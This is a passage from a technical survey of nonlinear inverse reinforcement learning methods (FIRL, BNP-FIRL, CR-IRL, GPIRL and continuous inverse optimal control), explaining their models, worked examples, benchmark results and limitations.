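Levine and colleagues attribute the difference to MMPBoost training its classifier on only two paths. If a motorcycle happened to be near the car on one path and not on the other, its presence separates the two paths as well as a relevant feature does. FIRL's tree has to fit the reward over the whole state space, so a test for the motorcycle would also divide all the other states. If their rewards don't depend on motorcycles, the test explains little of the variance in reward.

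This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately, since the two methods also differ in their objectives and in how they treat the old features. Levine and colleagues offer it as an intuition and leave the theoretical comparison to later work. They ran MMPBoost themselves, trying a variety of settings. The boosting researchers' own experiments used overhead imagery and robot sensors, where most features carried some information about the terrain. The comparison also left out LEARCH, whose multiplicative updates come from a method known to cope well with irrelevant features.

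### Where FIRL's assumptions bind

Because the constraints have no slack, FIRL depends on an expert who always acts optimally. If the expert turns left in a state once and right in the same state later, each action must exceed the other in value by ε, and no reward satisfies both constraints. Even after a single careless action, the program must find a reward that makes that action optimal, and the tree may then add a feature that fits the mistake. MMP would instead add a penalty to its objective for the violated constraint, and the MaxEnt model would assign the action a low probability.

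The tree also needs discrete tests, so a designer has to choose thresholds beforehand for each continuous measurement, such as the distance to a car. The learned reward can change only at those thresholds.

FIRL also divides the states into separate groups, so it can need many groups to represent a simple sum. Suppose a driver has one preference among four speeds and another among three lanes, and the reward is the sum of the two. A linear reward needs seven weights, while a tree needs up to twelve leaves, one for each combination, and enough demonstrations to determine the reward in each. FIRL therefore works best when the reward depends on a few combinations of conditions and is constant otherwise.

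Finally, the quadratic program covers every state and requires a model of every transition. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells with five actions, it has 2,048 unknowns and 5,120 constraints, which is manageable, but both numbers grow with the size of the map. LEARCH, by contrast, only has to run a planner such as A*, which may never examine most of the map.

### Letting the data decide how many conjunctions

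*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) kept the conjunctions but replaced the tree and the quadratic program with a probability model. Its method, BNP-FIRL, writes the reward as a weighted sum of conjunctions, several of which can apply to the same state. In the two-object example, it can express the true reward with just two features: "a" with weight −1 and "a and b" with weight +2.

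Each primitive feature can be present, negated or absent in a conjunction, so M primitive features give 3^M possible conjunctions. One of Choi and Kim's experiments has 128 primitive features, which give about 10⁶¹ conjunctions, too many for a program to try. Nobody knows in advance how many conjunctions are needed to represent the reward. Choi and Kim therefore define a prior, which is a probability distribution over sets of conjunctions chosen before seeing any data. Their prior favors small sets but puts no limit on their size.

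The prior uses a construction called the Indian buffet process, named after customers who choose dishes one after another and tend to take those that earlier customers took. Here the customers are primitive features and the dishes are conjunctions:

1. The first primitive feature joins a random number of conjunctions, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α.
2. The m-th primitive feature joins each existing conjunction with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier features in it.
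3. The m-th feature also starts a random number of new conjunctions, with mean α/m.

The expected number of conjunctions is then α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which grows only logarithmically with M and is about 5.4α for 128 primitive features. Each primitive feature in a conjunction is negated with probability 1/2. To handle irrelevant features, a separate random switch for each primitive feature can exclude it from all conjunctions at once.

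Choi and Kim modeled the expert as in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007). The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(ηQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterward, and η represents the expert's reliability. The MaxEnt model has a similar form, but its values account for possible future mistakes. Under either model, an action that is bad under a reward function makes that function less probable but doesn't rule it out, so both avoid FIRL's problem with inconsistent demonstrations.

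The prior and the expert model together give a probability to every combination of conjunctions and weights. BNP-FIRL explores these combinations by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that makes a long series of small random changes and keeps them at rates that make each combination turn up in proportion to its probability. One sweep works as follows:

1. For each primitive feature, resample the switch that includes or excludes it.
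2. For each primitive feature and conjunction, resample whether the feature is negated there.
3. For each primitive feature and conjunction, resample whether the feature belongs to the conjunction. Then propose some new conjunctions, and accept them with a probability that depends on how well they explain the demonstrations.
4. Propose a small random change to each weight, and accept or reject it in a similar way.

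The program averages the reward over all the samples to predict behavior. It shows the learned features from the most probable sample, because feature sets of different sizes have no meaningful average. Sampling requires a lot of planning. With 128 primitive features and 4 conjunctions, a sweep considers up to about 1,300 changes, and each one that alters the reward requires computing a new Q*.

### Objects, cars and taxis

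Choi and Kim compared BNP-FIRL with FIRL and with GPIRL, a later method by Levine and colleagues that models the reward as a random function without explicit conjunctions. The first comparison used objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with colored objects placed at random, where actions failed 30% of the time. The true reward was +1 in cells within distance 3 of color 1 and distance 2 of color 2, −2 in cells that met only the first condition, and 0 elsewhere. With four colors, there were 128 primitive features, each testing whether the nearest object of a given color was closer than j cells.

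Choi and Kim scored the methods by expected value difference, the true reward an agent loses on average by acting optimally for the learned reward instead of the true one. Each score covered ten training grids and, for each, ten new grids with the objects in different places. With optimal demonstrations of 20 steps each, BNP-FIRL outperformed FIRL and performed about as well as GPIRL. When the expert's policy included random actions at a rate of 0.2, BNP-FIRL outperformed both. Choi and Kim suspect that their model of the expert is particularly robust to noise.

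In one case BNP-FIRL found 4 features where FIRL produced 21:

| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | color 1 within 3, and color 2 within 2 |
| −11.53 | color 1 within 3, and color 2 not within 2 |
| −7.29 | color 1 within 3, color 2 not within 2, and color 3 within 9 |
| 0.51 | color 3 not within 9 |

The first two features are exactly the conditions in the true reward. The other two involve a color that doesn't matter. The summed weights make the penalty about 2.2 times the bonus when color 3 is near and about 1.2 times when it is not, whereas the true ratio is always 2. A person can still read this list and see what went wrong, which is difficult with 21 features and harder still with a method that has no explicit features.

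Choi and Kim attribute the gap between their method and FIRL mainly to FIRL's division of states into groups, which allows each state only one feature. The benchmark favored both methods because its true reward was built from conjunctions of the same tests they were given.

Their highway experiment resembled the outlaw task. The expert drove as fast as possible but avoided speeds 3 and 4 within distance 2 of a police vehicle, and the learner received 200 steps of optimal driving and 31 primitive features. BNP-FIRL did slightly worse than GPIRL, but both recovered rewards very similar to the true one. FIRL did not find good features, and its reward was very different from the true one. FIRL had succeeded in the tests by Levine and colleagues, so its success may depend on details of the highway and the demonstrations.

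The true reward was unknown in the last experiment. From GPS records of taxis in San Francisco, Choi and Kim selected 500 trips by 10 taxis, covering 1,137 miles in total on a network of 20,531 road segments. The primitive features described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and the angle of each turn. Each trip had its own destination and therefore its own planning problem. Choi and Kim left out FIRL and GPIRL because adapting them to multiple planning problems was not straightforward. They used five-fold cross-validation to test how well the learned rewards predicted held-out trips.

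| Method | Correct turns (%) | Correct share of route distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 | 32.91 |
| Weights set from feature counts | 83.79 | 43.42 |
| MaxEnt, linear | 80.27 | 42.80 |
| Bayesian, linear | 84.97 | 46.87 |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22 | 48.42 |
| BNP-FIRL, average reward | 86.28 | 48.70 |

The linear Bayesian method used the same model of the expert with all the primitive features, so comparing with it comes closest to showing what the conjunctions contributed. They added 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for routes. The linear Bayesian method beat the linear MaxEnt method by a larger margin, 4.7 points for turns and 4.1 for routes.

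The learned features also suggest that the reward was close to linear, as did Ziebart and colleagues' results in Pittsburgh. Of the nine features BNP-FIRL learned, six use a single primitive feature, such as "hard left turn", which has the largest penalty. The most interesting conjunction penalizes turns on a highway except soft right turns, which drivers make to take an exit ramp.

### Features from a gradient of zero

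FIRL and BNP-FIRL can only combine measurements that somebody supplied. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli introduced CR-IRL, which needs no primitive features for the reward because it derives the reward features from the expert's policy. They also objected that FIRL needs a model of the environment and has to compute complete optimal policies, neither of which CR-IRL requires.

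The method first fits a policy π(a|s) to the demonstrations, with a vector θ of k adjustable parameters. If the expert's policy is the best of its kind, no small change to θ can improve its expected return J, so the gradient of J is zero. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, writes this gradient as

∇J = Σ d(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over state-action pairs, d is the discounted visitation count and Q is the value of the action under the expert's policy. The program can compute ∇log π and estimate d from the demonstrations. Setting ∇J to zero therefore gives k linear equations for the unknown Q, and all their solutions together form a vector space. Its basis functions are the features.

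For instance, suppose that in some state the fitted policy draws the steering angle a from a bell curve with a fixed width and an adjustable center, which has been fitted to 10 degrees. The equation then requires Q to be uncorrelated with a under this distribution. A constant satisfies it, and so does −(a − 10)², which is highest where the expert steers. But +(a − 10)² also satisfies it, even though it makes the expert's center the worst possible choice.

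CR-IRL therefore has three phases:

1. Find a basis for the functions Q that satisfy the equations.
2. Turn each basis function into a reward feature by subtracting its average over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The result corresponds to the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. By a known result on reward shaping, the advantage function of an optimal policy is a reward under which that policy is still optimal.
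3. Combine the features into a reward for which J has a sharp peak at the expert's parameters, so that even a small deviation costs a lot.

In the last phase, the program computes each feature's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to θ. It discards features that curve upward in some directions and downward in others, and reverses the sign of those that curve upward in every direction. It then weights each remaining feature by its total curvature. Metelli and colleagues formulated an exact optimization, but found it too slow for almost all real problems.

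The choice of policy class matters more in CR-IRL than in the earlier methods. Metelli and colleagues show that a policy with more parameters leaves fewer possible rewards, and warn that it can overfit. With enough parameters, no useful reward is left. Suppose that in the two-object example the expert makes the right choice three times out of four at each start, and the policy has a separate parameter for each start. The equations then give the right and wrong choices equal Q, because an agent that could make the better choice more often, but would gain nothing by it, must be indifferent. After the subtraction in the second phase, every reward is zero. CR-IRL can learn from a noisy expert only because the policy class limits which changes the expert could have made.

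### Faster learning on the same task

Metelli and colleagues judged a learned reward mainly by how quickly a new agent learns from it. They first tested this on Taxi, a small simulated problem in which a driver picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. They used 100 demonstrations, from an expert with no added noise and from one that took random actions at a rate of 0.1. In both cases, an agent trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, learned faster from CR-IRL's reward than from the true reward. Directly copying the expert's actions was very sensitive to the noise.

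They also gave CR-IRL's features to the MaxEnt method. It performed poorly without the added noise because its estimate of the transition model was bad, and it learned very slowly with the noise.

The other two tests had continuous states and used 20 demonstrations each. One was a linear control problem with a quadratic cost. The agent learned faster and came closer to the expert's control parameter with CR-IRL's reward than with the true reward or either of two linear rewards based on hand-chosen features. In the other test, an underpowered car had to climb a hill, and the expert chose a random action 10% of the time. CR-IRL's reward again led to good policies faster than the true reward did, and these policies were better than a copy of the expert's policy.

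Metelli and colleagues had not expected CR-IRL's reward to outperform the true reward. It probably did so partly because an advantage function already includes the long-term consequences of each action. With the true reward in Taxi, the agent needs many trials to learn which early moves lead to reward later, whereas an advantage function scores each move immediately. This can't be the whole explanation, because CR-IRL also outperformed the expert's own advantage function in the linear control problem. The third phase, which favors rewards with a sharp peak, may account for the rest.

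The same property makes the reward harder to transfer to other environments. The reward reflects the consequences of actions in the training environment, so if a wall moves, the best action changes but the old one keeps its learned score. CR-IRL also defines its reward only for the state-action pairs in the demonstrations. In continuous problems it interpolates from the nearest of these pairs, and in other problems one can assign a large penalty to pairs the expert never tried. FIRL's conjunctions can be evaluated on any map with the same primitive features, but CR-IRL has no such features to evaluate on a new map, and none of the three experiments tested transfer.

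## Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (2011)

A reward learned on one map works on another only if it assigns sensible rewards to combinations of features absent from the demonstrations. FIRL assigns a reward to a new state by finding its leaf in a tree, but it requires thresholds chosen in advance and an expert who never makes a mistake. Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL), published by Levine and colleagues in 2011, requires neither. Like MaxEnt, it models the expert as noisy, but it replaces MaxEnt's weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process, under which states with similar features tend to have similar rewards.

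### Predicting rewards from similar states

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A mean and a kernel specify the process, and GPIRL sets the mean to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, so it determines how much knowing the reward at one point helps predict the reward at another.

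The most common kernel is the squared exponential. With a single feature it is

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ λ (x − x′)²).

Here β is the prior variance of the reward at any point, and λ sets how quickly the correlation between the rewards at two points falls with distance. With λ = 4, the correlation is 0.61 for points 0.5 apart and 0.0003 for points 2 apart.

Suppose the rewards at a few points are known. Let u be the vector of these rewards and K(u,u) the matrix of covariances between them. Let r be the rewards of all the states on a map, and K(r,u) the covariances between r and u. By the standard formula for normal distributions, r then has

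mean K(r,u)K(u,u)⁻¹u and covariance K(r,r) − K(r,u)K(u,u)⁻¹K(u,r).

For example, let the reward be −1 where the feature is 0 and +1 where it is 1, with β = 1 and λ = 4. K(u,u) has ones on its diagonal and e⁻², or about 0.135, off it. Multiplying its inverse by u gives −1.157 and +1.157, so the predicted reward at x is

1.157 · [exp(−2(x − 1)²) − exp(−2x²)].

| Feature value | Predicted reward | Standard deviation | Straight line through the two points |
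|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 5 |

Between the two points, the GP and the straight line give similar rewards. Beyond them, the line keeps rising, while the GP's prediction returns to the prior mean of zero. A FIRL tree with a threshold at 0.5 would predict +1 for every value above it.

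Returning to zero prevents extreme rewards in unfamiliar states, but it is not always cautious. If most of the learned rewards are negative, zero is relatively high, so an agent will prefer states unlike any in the demonstrations.

### Learning from actions instead of rewards

Ordinary GP regression needs pairs of inputs and outputs, such as feature vectors and noisy measurements of their rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner sees only actions, not rewards, and each action depends on the rewards of all the states it might lead to.

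GPIRL therefore treats u as unknown. It fixes a set of feature vectors, called inducing points, and searches for the rewards u at those points together with the kernel's settings, θ. By Bayes' rule, their probability given the demonstrations D is

P(u, θ | D) ∝ P(u, θ) · ∫ P(D | r) P(r | u, θ) dr.

P(D | r) is the probability of the demonstrations under the MaxEnt model, P(r | u, θ) is the normal distribution given above, and P(u, θ) is the prior.

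In regression with normally distributed noise, such an integral has a closed form. Here it does not, because the expert's choice probabilities come from the soft Bellman equations. Levine and colleagues avoid the integral with the deterministic training conditional, an approximation that sets the covariance of r given u to zero. It comes from work on large regression problems, for which Oh, in *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cites a 2003 paper by Seeger, Williams and Lawrence. With no variance left, the rewards of all states follow directly from u:

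r = K(r,u)K(u,u)⁻¹u.

Levine and colleagues argue that this suits their purpose, because the program would use this same mean to predict rewards on a new map.

Taking logarithms gives the objective that GPIRL maximizes:

Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] − ½ uᵀK(u,u)⁻¹u − ½ log |K(u,u)| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ).

The first sum runs over the demonstrated steps and is the MaxEnt log likelihood at r. The next three terms, where n is the number of inducing points, are the log probability of u under the GP, also called the GP's log marginal likelihood. The term with uᵀ penalizes rewards that are improbable under the kernel, such as very different values at two points where they should be similar. The determinant |K(u,u)| is small when the rewards at different points are strongly correlated, so its term favors kernels that describe simple functions. The last term is a prior on the kernel's settings.

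### Learning which features matter

With several features, the kernel has one relevance weight λⱼ for each:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − xⱼ′)²).

If a feature's weight is zero, two states that differ only in that feature have the same reward. If its weight is large, even a small difference in the feature lets the rewards vary independently. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so two states are similar only if they match on every relevant feature. The reward can therefore depend on combinations of features that nobody has listed, and the program doesn't have to search through conjunctions as FIRL does.

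The GP terms of the objective help to set these weights. In the one-feature example, the two middle terms, −½ uᵀK(u,u)⁻¹u − ½ log |K(u,u)|, have the following total:

| Rewards at 0 and 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | −1.1 | −48.9 |
| +1 and +1 | −0.9 | +1.1 |

If the demonstrations require different rewards at the two points, the larger weight scores about 48 higher. If the rewards can be equal, the smaller weight scores about 2 higher, and the feature loses most of its influence.

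Levine and colleagues add a penalty of Σⱼ log(λⱼ + 1) to encourage sparse weights. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09, so the penalty is smaller for large weights on a few features than for small weights on many. They tried several penalties, and this one gave the best results.

### Preventing a degenerate kernel

The preference for simple kernels causes a problem that does not arise in ordinary regression, where the measured outputs are fixed. GPIRL can change the rewards u. If it sets them all to zero and shrinks all the relevance weights toward zero, the rewards at different inducing points become perfectly correlated, so the determinant of K(u,u) approaches zero and −½ log |K(u,u)| grows without limit. The other terms stay finite, so the best solution would be the all-zero reward. Shrinking β toward zero has the same effect.

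A related problem arises when two inducing points differ only in irrelevant features. Their rewards must then be equal, so one of the points is redundant and K(u,u) has no inverse.

Regression programs often avoid this by adding noise to the outputs. GPIRL learns noiseless rewards, so Levine and colleagues add noise to the positions of the inducing points in feature space instead. If each coordinate has noise with variance σ², the expected squared difference between two points in feature j is (xⱼ − xⱼ′)² + 2σ². Putting this into the kernel gives, for two different points,

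k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − xⱼ′)² − σ² Σⱼ λⱼ).

The method fixes 2σ² at 0.01. If the weights sum to 4, two points that agree on all relevant features have a correlation of 0.98 instead of 1, so the covariance matrix has an inverse.

The extra term vanishes when all the weights go to zero, so it does not stop the reward from collapsing to zero everywhere. To prevent this, the prior P(θ) includes the term −½ tr(K(u,u)⁻²), which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of K(u,u)⁻¹. As two points become perfectly correlated, these entries grow without limit, and faster than the logarithm that causes the collapse.

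In the one-feature example without position noise, the penalty from this term is 1.1 at λ = 4 and about 1,275 at λ = 0.04, so it would reverse the preference for the smaller weight in the second row of the table. With more features, the relevant ones can keep the inducing points apart while the weights of the others fall. A larger β also reduces the penalty, to 0.13 at λ = 0.04 and β = 100.

### A kernel for sharp thresholds

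The squared exponential kernel describes rewards that change smoothly. Many rewards instead jump at a threshold, as when a penalty applies only within three cells of an object. A kernel flexible enough to fit this jump is also flexible everywhere else, so learning that the reward is flat beyond the jump takes more data.

Levine and colleagues therefore offer a second kernel, which first passes each feature through an S-shaped function:

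w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ)).

The center m marks where the reward may change quickly, and ℓ sets the width of that region. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 2, 4 and 10 become 0.007, 0.993 and almost exactly 1. The kernel treats 2 and 4 as very different but 4 and 10 as nearly the same, although the second pair is three times as far apart. The program learns a center and width for each feature along with the other settings, so a designer no longer has to choose the thresholds. The reward can still take any smooth shape within the region around m.

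The S-curve used for warping is flat far from its center, so noise in a feature hardly changes its warped value there, and two inducing points can again become indistinguishable. To prevent this, Levine and colleagues add a learned amount of noise in the flat regions.

The flat regions also make the search harder. If ℓ becomes small while m is in the wrong place, a slight shift of m changes almost nothing, so the gradient can't be used to find the right threshold.

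### The full procedure and its cost

GPIRL learns a reward as follows:

1. Choose the inducing points. Levine and colleagues use the feature vectors of all states on the demonstrated paths and add randomly chosen states until they reach the desired number.
2. Choose starting values for u and θ.
3. Compute K(u,u) and K(r,u), and from them the reward r of every state on the training map.
4. Solve the soft Bellman equations for Q and V, and compute the objective.
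5. Compute the gradient with respect to u and θ, and use it to improve both. The program uses L-BFGS, a standard optimizer for smooth functions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the objective stops improving.

In step 5, each demonstrated action affects a state's reward through a derivative. This derivative is the model's expected number of discounted visits to that state after the action, minus the expected number before the expert chose. If the expert turns toward a road, the step raises the reward of road states. The kernel then spreads this change to states with similar features, including states the expert never visited.

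On a new map, the program computes the covariances between the new states and the inducing points, multiplies them by K(u,u)⁻¹u, and plans with the resulting rewards. It needs no new demonstrations or further optimization.

The time to invert K(u,u) grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. On a map of 1,024 states, using 128 inducing points instead of all the states makes the inversion roughly 500 times faster. Building the matrix takes time proportional to the number of features times the square of the number of points. The number of states affects only K(r,u), and the time to compute it grows linearly. In principle very few points can be enough. Two well-placed points, for example, can represent a reward with two constant regions. But nobody knows the regions beforehand, so the points have to cover the range of feature values.

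Even with linear growth, GPIRL can be too slow, because step 4 also covers every state and the optimizer repeats it many times. Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn a reward from skilled players of a 15-second web game in which players touch targets with a cursor. They had struggled to design features that gave good linear rewards, so GPIRL seemed particularly promising. But it never finished within an acceptable time on their large state space, which they blamed mainly on its running time growing linearly with the number of states. They instead added a kernel to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

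The objective can also have several local optima, a common problem in GP models with learned kernels. Levine and colleagues repeated the optimization from a few random starting points, and found that the warped kernel needed these restarts to reach a good solution consistently. They expected more complex kernels to need stronger optimization methods.

### The two objects with a kernel

In the first two demonstrations of the two-object example, the expert chose "both objects" over "object 2 only" and "neither" over "object 1 only". We place an inducing point at each of the four feature combinations. To keep the arithmetic short, we also fix the kernel at β = 1, with a relevance weight of 4 on each feature and no position noise, so GPIRL only has to find four rewards.

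| Cell | True reward | After two demonstrations | After three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near neither object | 0 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Near object 2 only | 0 | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Near object 1 only | −1 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Near both objects | +1 | +0.27 | +0.57 |

With two demonstrations, GPIRL places the expert's two cells above the other two, as MMPBoost and FIRL's optimization step did. Adding the third demonstration, "both" over "neither", puts the cells in the true order, except that "neither" and "object 2 only" should be tied and are not. GPIRL needs no tree or product feature to do this because its kernel treats all four combinations as separate points from the start.

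The learned rewards are smaller than the true ones because the GP prior pulls them toward zero and only three expert choices counteract it. After two demonstrations, the model gives each of the expert's choices a probability of only 0.63. Repeating the same demonstrations would increase the differences between the learned rewards.

### A different model of the expert

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, also put a GP on the reward, but used a different likelihood. At each observed state, their method draws a graph with an edge from the expert's action to each alternative. An edge from action a to action a′ has the likelihood

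Φ( (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise. If the values differ by 1 and σ = 1, the better of two actions has a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.73 under the MaxEnt model. The models differ more for serious mistakes. When the better action is worth 5 more, the probability of choosing the worse one is about 0.0002 under Qiao and Beling's model and 0.007 under MaxEnt, so a single bad mistake in the data can distort their reward more.

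Qiao and Beling's method computes Q by assuming that the expert keeps following the observed policy after the current action. Q is then a linear function of the rewards, and for a fixed kernel, every local optimum in the search for the most probable reward is also global. GPIRL, by contrast, has to solve the soft Bellman equations again whenever the reward changes. Qiao and Beling also show that if the expert's optimal action is known in every state, the most probable reward under a normal prior solves a convex quadratic program. They report better accuracy than an established algorithm, but only on small numerical problems.

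### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL mainly on two simulated benchmarks with known true rewards. The first was objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid of randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer color. The true reward is positive near both outer color 1 and outer color 2, and negative near outer color 1 alone. No other colors affect it. Choi and Kim later used objectworld with the same reward rule to compare BNP-FIRL with GPIRL.

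The learner receives either continuous or discrete features. With C possible colors, there are 2C continuous features, each the distance to the nearest object with a given inner or outer color. The discrete features are 32 yes-or-no tests of each distance, so two colors give 4 continuous or 128 discrete features. The true reward depends on only two features in either case.

The score is again the expected value difference, which is the expected sum of discounted true rewards under the optimal policy for the true reward, minus the same sum under the optimal policy for the learned reward. A score of zero means the learned reward is as good for planning as the true one. Changes to the learned reward that don't affect planning, such as doubling every learned reward, don't change the score. The score also depends on the scale of the true reward and on the discount, so scores from different benchmarks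 are not comparable. In the two-object example, the closest weighted sum has an expected value difference of 1.

Levine and colleagues learned each reward on one grid and scored it on that grid. To test transfer, they also scored it on 4 new grids with the objects in other places (their conference poster gives the number as 10). They repeated every test 8 times. Each demonstration was a path of 8 steps, and the number of demonstrations ranged from 4 to 128. The comparison methods were FIRL, linear MaxEnt, and MaxEnt with a Laplace prior, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

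With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen paths contain 128 steps, so they can visit at most an eighth of the grid's 1,024 cells. The other methods improved with more paths but always performed worse than GPIRL. Switching from discrete to continuous features had little effect on GPIRL, which used the warped kernel for the continuous ones, but made linear MaxEnt considerably worse. A weighted sum of distances cannot express a single threshold, let alone a combination of two. Levine and colleagues did not test FIRL on continuous features because it cannot use them.

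Another set of tests used 32 paths throughout and increased the number of colors from 2 to 12. With 12 colors there are 24 continuous or 768 discrete features, of which two still determine the reward. GPIRL maintained its accuracy, so the relevance weights discounted the irrelevant features as intended.

The demonstrations came from the stochastic MaxEnt policy, which is also GPIRL's model of the expert. This gave GPIRL an advantage over FIRL, which assumes an optimal expert. In one example, FIRL learned an overly complex reward under which even the expert's mistakes were optimal. Linear MaxEnt uses the same expert model as GPIRL, so comparing these two gives better evidence that the nonlinear reward helps. Choi and Kim later found that BNP-FIRL outperformed GPIRL on the same benchmark when the noise instead came from random actions at a fixed rate.

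Levine and colleagues also ran LEARCH, MMPBoost, linear MMP, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and a game-theoretic method called MWAL. They report that GPIRL, FIRL and MaxEnt consistently produced better results than all of these, and give the detailed scores in a supplement. They scored deterministic policies to avoid penalizing margin-based methods, which have no model of random choices. The tests still differed from the problems for which LEARCH was built. On Crusher, LEARCH learned from long paths to a goal, with features that engineers had refined for years. In Objectworld, the demonstrations are short fragments of noisy behavior, transitions are random and many features are irrelevant. Boosting did poorly under those conditions, but the experiments don't show which of them was responsible.

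### Driving near police

The second benchmark resembles the highway in the FIRL experiments. An agent drives on a three-lane road, where it can change lanes and go up to four times as fast as the other traffic. Each of the other vehicles is a car or a motorcycle, either civilian or police. The features give the agent's speed and lane and the distances to the nearest vehicle of each kind ahead and behind. The rule to learn is again to drive fast except near police. The limit here is twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle.

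Levine and colleagues first used 2 to 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each on a highway 64 car lengths long. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the earlier methods on the training highway but much better on new ones. They conclude that the earlier methods had learned reasonable rewards in terms of the wrong features. With continuous features, linear methods did badly even on the training highway. A second rule, which forbade speeding in the right lane, gave similar results.

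They then replaced the synthetic demonstrations with up to 16 from a human driver who was trying to follow the police rule. This removed the advantage GPIRL had when the demonstrations were drawn from its own model. Although the human drove suboptimally, GPIRL still learned a reward that reflected the intended rule more accurately than the other methods did. In pictures of the learned rewards at top speed, GPIRL's reward penalizes speeding near police vehicles, while those of FIRL and the sparse version of MaxEnt do not capture this relationship accurately. According to Levine and colleagues' project page, these two were the next-best methods on the task, so LEARCH and MMPBoost did worse here too.

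GPIRL scored about as well with human demonstrations as with synthetic ones, which Levine and colleagues take as a sign that the MaxEnt model describes real human errors reasonably well. The evidence is limited. The human test used a single simulated driving task, and according to their poster, the scores compare the learned policy with the stochastic policy under the true reward. That policy makes mistakes, so it is easier to match than an optimal one.

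Levine and colleagues chose both benchmarks to be difficult for linear methods. They expect MaxEnt to perform about as well as GPIRL when a designer already knows features whose weighted sum gives the reward, but say this is often hard to ensure. The taxi routes in Pittsburgh and San Francisco seem to be a case where such features were known.

### The unused variance

A GP also gives a standard deviation for each predicted reward. In the one-feature example, the predictions at 0.5 and 3 are both close to zero, but their standard deviations are 0.59 and 1.00. The standard deviation is smaller at 0.5 because that value lies between two informative points, while the prediction at 3 is little more than the prior. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes GPIRL's output as the mean of a normal distribution over possible rewards, and the program plans with only this mean.

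Levine and colleagues suggest that a conservative agent could use the variance to avoid states whose reward is uncertain, and that a learner could ask the expert for more demonstrations where the variance is high.

However, this variance covers only part of the uncertainty. The formula treats the rewards at the inducing points as known, although GPIRL inferred them from behavior that many other rewards could explain. In the two-object example, each of the four cells has an inducing point, so the formula gives all four a standard deviation of zero after just two demonstrations. Yet those demonstrations don't show whether "both objects" is better than "neither", and the learned reward wrongly makes them equal.

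## Gaussian process costs for continuous trajectories (2012)

GPIRL solves the soft Bellman equations for every state each time it changes the reward, which is manageable on a grid of 1,024 cells. But a robot arm with two joints has four continuous state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, and dividing each variable into ten values gives 10,000 cells. With eight joints there are 10¹⁶. Arenz (2013), in *Inverse Optimal Control*, says this computation makes GPIRL infeasible in continuous or high-dimensional problems. FIRL's quadratic program has the same problem. LEARCH and MMPBoost call a planner in every round, so learning a cost takes far longer than planning with it.

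*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) removed both the planner and the sum over states from the learning loop. (Inverse optimal control is another name for inverse reinforcement learning.) The method considers the reward only near each demonstrated path, and tests whether small changes to the expert's actions would have lowered the total reward.

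### Expanding the reward around a demonstration

The method assumes deterministic moves and a fixed number of steps. The state x_t then follows from the previous state and the action u_t, so a starting state and a list of actions determine the whole path. Let u now stand for that list, written as one long vector, and r(u) for the total reward along the path. Under the MaxEnt model, the probability density of the expert's actions is

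P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ.

The integral runs over every action sequence ũ the expert could have chosen, and computing it is what makes the earlier approach intractable. Levine and Koltun replace the reward inside it with a second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstration. With v = ũ − u,

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + g·v + ½ vᵀHv.

Here the gradient g lists how fast the total reward changes with each action, and the Hessian H holds the second derivatives. The factor exp(r(u)) now appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The remaining integral is that of a bell curve, which has a closed form if the reward curves downward in every direction. This step is known as the Laplace approximation, and it gives

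log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where d is the number of action values along the path. The last term is a constant.

The first term is zero when the gradient is zero, as it is when the demonstration is at a local peak of the reward. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the extra reward the expert would have collected by moving to the top of the fitted quadratic. The second term favors sharp peaks and rules out the all-zero reward, which would otherwise fit every demonstration perfectly because its gradient is zero everywhere. A flat reward has |−H| = 0, which makes the logarithm in the second term minus infinity.

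The two terms also balance each other. Suppose a driver makes a single choice, the car's position u across the lane, and the reward is −(k/2)(u − m)². The gradient is −k(u − m) and the Hessian is −k, so each demonstration contributes

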